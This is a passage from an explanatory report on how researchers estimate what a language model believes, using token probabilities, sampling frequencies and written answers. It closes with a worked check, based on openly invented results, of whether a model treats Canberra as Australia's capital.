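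The first token may be getting less informative as models write longer replies. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) took the 20 most probable opening tokens for each problem and had the model write a reply starting with each one. A base model was right 70.0% of the time when it started with the most probable token and 55.3% of the time when it started with the 20th. Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token, yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever token came first. These tokens opened full solutions and were not answer letters. But if an evaluator takes the first token of such a reply as the answer, its high probability is weak evidence that the model is right.

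### When the probabilities are unavailable

When a model's parameters aren't public, access to its probabilities depends on the provider and often on the particular model. In 2025, *MORABLES*, a test of moral reasoning with fables, could compare answer letters using the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not offer these probabilities. Providers change this access between models, so a test that depends on it may not be repeatable on a model's successor.

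For reasoning models, access to log-probabilities would solve only part of the problem, because the probability of the final answer mostly reflects the reasoning the model has just written.

Evaluators can instead read the written answer, either by matching it to the options or by having another model classify it. They can also ask the same question many times and estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may closely approximate these frequencies. If 70 of 100 replies are "Yes", the probability of "Yes" is probably between about 0.61 and 0.79.

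Estimating probabilities by sampling works for common answers but not for whole sentences. A sentence with a probability of three in ten million, like the one about Paris at the start of this report, would appear about once in three million samples. Evaluators therefore can't run most minimal-pair tests on closed models and have to ask the models about the sentences instead.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that models should construct and explain their own answers. This is closer to how people use the models, and it removes the clues that answer options can give. But a written answer is still one piece of behavior, and a model that has learned to repeat a falsehood will write it.

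### A worked check of one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sydney is a useful alternative because it is larger and people write about it more. The table below contains invented results. For the completions, it shows the log-probability of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney", so positive numbers favor Canberra.

| Check | Text | Result |
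|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The capital of Australia is" | +2.3 |
| Paraphrase | "Australia's capital city is" | +2.0 |
| Paraphrase | "The city that serves as Australia's capital is" | +1.6 |
| Negation | "The capital of Australia is not" | −0.7 |
| Without the question | "The city is" | −2.1 |
| Verdict | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | yes-no score 0.97 |
| Verdict | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | yes-no score 0.06 |
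| Consequence | "Our new ambassador to Australia needs a home near the embassy. Which city should she search in?" | Canberra in 19 of 20 replies |

In the original sentence, "Canberra" is about 10 times as probable as "Sydney". Without the question, "Sydney" is about 8 times as probable as "Canberra". Mentioning Australia's capital therefore multiplied the odds in favor of "Canberra" by about 80, so the preference can't come from the name's familiarity. "Canberra" is also more probable in the paraphrases, so the model is unlikely to have memorized a single sentence.

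After "not", "Sydney" is twice as probable as "Canberra", as it should be. This is weak evidence by itself, since "Sydney" is the more common word. Adding "not" divided the odds in favor of "Canberra" by 20, which is stronger evidence. The verdicts agree with the completions, and the model correctly answers the question about the ambassador, which doesn't use the word "capital". However, texts about embassies in Australia also mention Canberra, so a careful researcher would test several consequences.

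Other results would support different conclusions:

| Pattern | What a researcher could conclude |
|---|---|
| Canberra wins in the original sentence but loses in both paraphrases | That sentence is probable. There is little evidence about the fact. |
| Canberra wins in every completion, and "not" hardly changes the odds | The model associates Canberra with Australia's capital. It may not have learned the relation. |
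| Canberra wins in the completions, but the verdicts are wrong | The model can retrieve the name, but either it can't judge the claim or the question format fails. |
| Sydney wins in the completions, but the verdicts and consequences favor Canberra | The completions reflect familiarity or writing habits. The model has the information and uses it. |
| The completions and verdicts favor Canberra, but the consequences favor Sydney | The model has learned to give the right answer, but it doesn't use the fact in these tasks. |
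| Everything favors Canberra | The model treats Canberra as the capital across the tasks tested. |

Only the last pattern comes close to what people ordinarily mean by belief, but it doesn't give a single credence. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.91, the yes-no score is 0.97, and the share of replies is 0.95. The researcher could reasonably report that the model is confident, but has no basis for choosing among the three figures.

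Running the same checks on Turkey, Brazil and Canada, whose largest cities are also not their capitals, would show whether Australia is typical. The set should include a few countries like France, where the largest city is the capital. Otherwise, a model could pass by avoiding the most famous city.
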